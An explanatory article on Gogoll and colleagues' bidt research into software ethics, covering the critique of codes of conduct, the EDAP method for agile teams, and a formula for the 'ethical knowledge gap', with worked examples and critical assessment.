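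The claim about responsibility does not depend on the claim about understanding. A company that releases an assistant can test it first, withdraw it later and pay for the damage it causes. This would be true even if the assistant understood the context perfectly. Whether assistants do understand it is an empirical question, and the answer can change as models improve.

Developers can take on the role Gogoll describes only if they have time for it. If assistants produce code faster than people can review it, people are still responsible for the result but exercise no judgment over the parts nobody reads.

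## Ethics in software development at bidt

Developers make many small decisions that nobody above them specifies, and some of these raise ethical questions. Gogoll and his colleagues at bidt first argued against relying on codes of conduct for such decisions, then proposed a method for software teams. In 2026 he tried to explain why good intentions so often fail to affect the product.

### Which decisions belong to developers

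In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber, Kacianka, Pretschner, Nida-Rümelin and Timo Greger begin by limiting developers' responsibility. They take a robot that cares for elderly people as their example and sort the decisions about it into four levels.

| Level | Question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Should robots care for the elderly? | Society |
| Company strategy | Should we build such a robot, and with what business model? | The company |
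| Product design | What should the robot be able to do? | The project team |
| Development | How do we build these features? | The development team |

Other people have settled the first three questions by the time developers start work, but the fourth still leaves room for choice. The robot seems to need a camera to see its surroundings, but developers can often choose whether the robot stores the footage, whether it blurs people or turns them into cartoon figures, and whether it stops recording when a patient undresses. If developers notice that management may have overlooked a serious problem at a higher level, they have a duty to check.

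This division keeps developers from taking the blame for things they do not control, such as Airbnb's effect on rents. In *Ethics and software*, a bidt interview about the project, Nida-Rümelin said that making every technician responsible for ethically sensitive issues would completely overburden them. But a team that treats the higher levels as settled may build excellent privacy features into a product that nobody should sell. Gogoll and his co-authors say little about what developers should do if management knows about a problem and goes ahead anyway.

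### Five faults of codes of conduct

The usual ethical guidance for developers is a code of conduct, such as the one published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. More than a hundred such codes exist, and they largely agree on values. Gogoll and colleagues cite a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which mention transparency. They argue that this agreement is of little use because the codes have five faults.

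The underlying fault is underdetermination, meaning that a general value does not settle what to do in a particular case. Gogoll and colleagues compare two apps that track location, one to enforce anti-doping rules for professional athletes and the other to help drivers find the shortest route to their vacation. People may accept a loss of privacy in the first app that would appall them in the second, but nobody could work this out from a list of values that contains both "privacy" and "transparency".

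They explain the problem with the efficiency frontier, a concept from economics. Some designs could offer more privacy without any loss of transparency, or the reverse. Once developers have made all such improvements, they are on the frontier, where more of one value means less of the other. A code does not specify which point they should choose. The ACM acknowledges in its own code that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

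The other four faults are bad habits that this vagueness encourages. Developers can cherry-pick the value that is easiest to satisfy or that justifies what they already wanted to do. They can become indifferent, because undisputed values that can support contradictory actions seem to require nothing in particular. They may also apply values only after the product is finished, since a value does not specify how to achieve it. They may rely on gut feeling, which can work for familiar problems but is a poor guide to new ones.

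Gogoll and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, who asked participants to make decisions about hypothetical cases. Telling them to consider the ACM code had no observed effect compared with a control group. This is evidence against relying on a code alone to guide developers. It does not show what happens when a company enforces its code, or when developers have worked with one for years. An older study based on 57 interviews in business found that some codes influenced behavior, though fewer than half did.

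The critique mainly concerns codes as a guide to hard choices, but codes have other uses. Colleagues can judge a developer's conduct by a code, and a developer who refuses an order can point to one. Many ethical failures in software are oversights, such as storing data that nobody needs, and a code can prevent these by reminding developers, even if it cannot resolve a dilemma. Gogoll's own 2026 paper cites research by Madaio and colleagues, who found that work on fairness in AI lasts only where organizations support it with things like checklists and routines.

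In an interview with bidt, Gogoll described "ethics washing" as a possible gap between what companies say about ethical software and what they do. He thought it could sometimes work as a strategy but could ruin a company's reputation if people noticed. He also said that there is no checklist for morally good software, because software depends too much on its context.

### The EDAP method

EDAP, the bidt project on ethics in software teams, replaces a list of values with a three-step process. The team first identifies the values at stake, and it can still use codes of conduct as a starting point. It then deliberates about those values and implements the result in the software.

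For the second step, Gogoll and colleagues suggest questions from the three main traditions of moral philosophy. The team asks whether it would want the feature in all similar situations (duty-based ethics), whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, given what the team cannot know (consequentialism), and which attitudes the feature encourages or undermines (virtue ethics). The team also considers how the answers fit into a desirable way of life.

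The care robot is mainly meant to let people live independently for as long as possible. With a camera, it can detect a fall and call for help, and doctors could use the recordings to follow the progress of dementia. But patients may not want the robot to film them naked or to reveal where they keep their valuables. The team could make the robot skip certain scenes, blur those that doctors need, and give only doctors access to the recordings.

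The tests can conflict, and Gogoll and colleagues offer no rule for such cases because they do not believe any single moral theory covers them all. Deliberation therefore does not determine a single answer either. A team can cherry-pick arguments just as it can cherry-pick values, and a group under pressure may talk itself into the cheapest option. Deliberation still has an advantage over a code because somebody has to give a reason, which colleagues can challenge and the team can write down.

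*Empowered and Embedded* (Zuber, Kacianka et al., 2021) explains how the method fits into agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles and decide much of the detail themselves. In Scrum, the most common form, a cycle is called a sprint and usually lasts two to four weeks. Before each sprint, the developers and a "product owner", who represents customers and users, choose which items to build next from a list of requirements. The ethical discussion belongs in this planning step, where general goals become concrete tasks. For the care robot, "the patient can switch off the camera" could go on the list next to "the robot detects a fall".

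Zuber and colleagues give five reasons why agile development suits this kind of discussion:

- Many companies already use it, so they would not have to adopt a new way of working. In a 2020 industry survey, 95% of respondents said their organizations used agile methods, though some may use only parts of them.
- Flat hierarchies give developers the freedom to act on a concern.
- Team members already share what they know, so they are more likely to notice problems that arise between different parts of the software.
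- Each sprint produces a working version, which gives the team something concrete to discuss.
- Planning meetings have a time limit, about four hours for a two-week sprint, so the discussion has to end in a decision or a deliberate postponement.

The time limit prevents endless debate, but it also lets a team postpone an unwelcome question from one sprint to the next.

Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that agile development is harder to use in regulated industries such as medicine, aviation and cars, and for physical products, large projects and hierarchical companies. This makes the method a poor fit for self-driving cars and for the care robot, which is a physical product and possibly a medical one. More generally, the method is hardest to apply to much of the software that can physically injure people, although such projects often have separate safety analyses.

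In 2020, McLennan and colleagues proposed an alternative: putting an ethicist on every development team. The EDAP researchers object that this would cost too much and that too few ethicists understand software. Specialists also do not always get to decide. Gogoll and colleagues cite Google's handling of requests to remove personal information from search results. In at least some cases, an engineer flagged the request as a bug and in effect decided it, without a final review by the legal team.

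### The textbook and the missing trial

Gogoll and Zuber explain the approach more fully in their 2026 textbook, which has 134 pages and has been online since November 2025. It is for practitioners, product managers, policymakers and students. Separate chapters cover how to spot what is morally significant in a design and how to choose between conflicting values, such as safety and autonomy. The last chapter is about how a company's organization can make ethical deliberation possible.

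The book also distinguishes two kinds of values. "Techno-generic" values arise from the technology. Anyone who builds a machine-learning system that classifies people has to think about fairness, whatever the system is for. "Domain-specific" values come from the field in which people use the software, such as healing in medicine or proportionality in policing. A classification error matters much more if the system allocates medical treatment than if it recommends films. Universities can teach engineers about techno-generic values in advance, but for domain-specific values a team needs people who know the field.

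The chapter on organizations addresses a problem that Gogoll had raised in his 2022 summary, where he wrote that practical solutions were rare and that more work on management structures was needed. When the project ended, he told bidt that developers need time, resources and incentives to raise ethical questions.

No trial of EDAP in a company appears to have been published. Zuber and colleagues suggested that firms could experiment, for example by discussing ethics after a daily meeting once every two weeks or by adding requirements that reflect the experience of minorities. bidt's *Ethics in agile software development (EDAP)* lists only academic papers and the textbook as results. So it is unknown whether teams that use the method build better software than teams with a good checklist or no ethics procedure.

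Rattay et al. (2025) studied other ethics tools and found that introducing them upsets established roles and responsibilities in an organization and makes people less certain about the right thing to do. They call the resulting strain "moral stress". EDAP could have the same effect, since it involves developers in decisions for which they may have had no clear mandate.

### The ethical knowledge gap

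In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll describes three mechanisms that keep relevant knowledge from the people who make a decision.

The first is the dispersal of knowledge, an idea he takes from Hayek. A developer may know that a program keeps users' data for 72 hours after they ask for it to be deleted, while only someone in another department knows what the company promised those users. In a market, prices convey some scattered knowledge, so a buyer can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. Companies have no such signal for ethical problems. Telling developers to report anything with ethical implications does not solve this, because they often lack the context to know what those implications are.

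The second mechanism is an "interpretive deficit", in which people know a fact but do not see it as an ethical matter. An engineer sees keeping the data for 72 hours as a trade-off between storage and speed, and that description seems complete. Experience may not help, because senior developers know more about the users but are also more used to thinking in technical categories. Gogoll presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

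Logging is another of his examples. A developer who logs what a program does to find errors may not notice that the logs also reveal users' private behavior. Yet in the interview on ethics and software, Pretschner recommended logging as an ethical safeguard, because a record of who viewed certain data can deter abuse. Developers therefore have to ask what a log records and who can read it.

The third mechanism is a loss of credibility. Colleagues trust developers on how the code works but not necessarily on whether it is fair. They may turn a developer's ethical concern into a technical question, pass it to another department or dismiss it as none of the developer's business. After a while, developers may stop raising such concerns.

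Gogoll illustrates all three with an invented insurance company. Its engineers build a system that calculates customers' risk scores. One step uses their addresses to add demographic data about the neighborhood, so the scores partly reflect race and income even though race is not one of the variables. The engineers know this, and the actuaries know that the scores affect the price of health and life insurance. The lawyers know that many jurisdictions forbid pricing by race but that the law on substitutes for race is unclear. The marketing team knows that the company advertises its AI as fair. Management knows that the company should avoid substitutes for race, but nobody knows all five facts.

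The engineer could suspect a problem from the first fact alone but is used to thinking of the step as a way to improve predictions. If the engineer objects, a manager may ask for a statistical analysis or refer the matter to the lawyers. The lawyers do not understand the step and advise the team to "proceed with caution", which gives the engineers no guidance. Or the team may reply that it only builds the model and that the actuaries decide how to use it.

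Asking for a statistical analysis can be a reasonable response, though. The engineer may be wrong about how strongly the data affect prices, and a careful company would want to find out. The request is a problem only if nobody acts on the result. The example also cannot show that Gogoll is right to believe missing knowledge matters more than bad incentives, because the neighborhood data make the company's predictions more accurate and so give it a financial reason not to examine their use too closely.

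Gogoll adds that companies miss opportunities to do good for the same reasons. The product owner of a job platform may know that many users have taken time off to care for children, but not that the software ranks people lower for career gaps. Someone who knew both facts could remove the penalty, or even have the platform present care work to employers as useful experience.

### Does fixing one mechanism help?

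Gogoll also expresses the gap as a formula. For a decision *d*, *R*(*d*) is the set of ethically relevant relations, each of which links a fact about how the software works to a fact about its use. *U*(*d*) is the set of those relations that somebody recognizes and communicates successfully enough to influence the decision. The vertical bars stand for the number of relations in each set:

*G*(*d*) = 1 − |*U*(*d*)| / |*R*(*d*)|

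In his example, a decision involves ten relevant relations. Because knowledge is dispersed, only six are visible to anyone in the company. People recognize three of these as ethical matters, and only one influences the decision. The gap is therefore 1 − 1/10, or 0.9.

Gogoll's own example contradicts his claim that closing one of the three mechanisms while leaving the others intact "produces no net improvement". If the company took all three recognized relations seriously, three would influence the decision instead of one, and the gap would fall to 0.7. The table extends the example to other measures, on the assumption that each mechanism a measure leaves alone still lets through the same share: six in ten relations become visible, people recognize half of those, and a third of the recognized ones influence the decision.

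| What the company fixes | Relations that influence the decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dispersal only | about 1.7 | about 0.83 |
| Recognition only | 2 | 0.8 |
| Credibility only | 3 | 0.7 |
| Recognition and credibility | 6 | 0.4 |
| All three | 10 | 0 |

Each measure helps on its own, but none closes the gap, so Gogoll's weaker claim that no single measure is enough holds. His stronger claim is true only if another mechanism completely blocks a measure's effect. For example, if managers ignore every ethical concern, teaching developers to recognize more of them changes nothing.

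The table also supports his advice to combine measures. Fixing recognition alone adds one relation and fixing credibility alone adds two, but fixing both adds five. A company that can afford only one measure should still take it, and in this example it should fix credibility.

The formula counts only justified concerns, whereas a real company also has to spend time on mistaken ones. Taking every concern seriously is therefore less attractive than the figure of 0.7 makes it look. The formula also gives every relation the same weight, so a team that prevents racial discrimination but misses nine trivial matters still has a gap of 0.9.

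It does not fit the insurance case well either. Gogoll counts a relation as visible only if one person has all the facts it requires, and nobody at the insurer has all five. But the engineer can warn that the scores partly reflect race without knowing all five, and that warning could be enough to start an inquiry. His conclusion that ethical software development is "structurally blocked" without a combined remedy therefore looks too pessimistic.

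The paper is conceptual and reports no new data. Gogoll calls the formula a sketch, not a fully usable model. A company could not easily calculate its own gap, because it would first have to list all the relations its staff had missed. He draws on studies by other researchers, who found, for example, that engineers often see harm as another team's responsibility. These findings are consistent with his account but do not show how much each mechanism contributes.

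### Limits of agile methods

Gogoll's remedy is a "translation layer". It would bring knowledge about users to developers and technical knowledge to everyone else, give developers a vocabulary for ethical problems, and make their ethical observations a required part of decisions. He maps the three steps of EDAP onto these tasks but leaves the exact arrangement to each company, because no outsider has the local knowledge to design it.

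He considers agile development only a partial solution. Flat hierarchies can make developers more credible, and regular meetings give them a chance to talk. But developers cannot discuss a problem they do not recognize, even in a meeting. If they see the 72-hour delay in deleting data as a technical detail, they will not mention it when they review their work.

The product owner is another weak point. This person is supposed to connect users and developers but usually lacks detailed knowledge of the code, and so cannot ask about relevant details that the developers do not mention.

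Gogoll also has doubts about short cycles. In 2021, he and his colleagues saw them as an advantage because a working version makes ethical questions concrete, but in 2026 he warned that they also keep a team focused on what it can finish in the next few weeks. These views are compatible because a prototype makes it easier to judge a particular camera setting but does not prompt anyone to ask whether the robot needs a camera. He therefore wants teams to discuss basic values before the first sprint and to return to them regularly in what he calls "ethical interrupts".

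These limits strengthen the case for bringing in outsiders. Developers who lack the concepts to notice an ethical problem may not acquire them through more discussion among themselves. The EDAP researchers had good practical reasons to reject a permanent ethicist on every team, but they accepted that ethicists could act as consultants. An ethicist or an expert on the users could join the "ethical interrupts" without attending every meeting.
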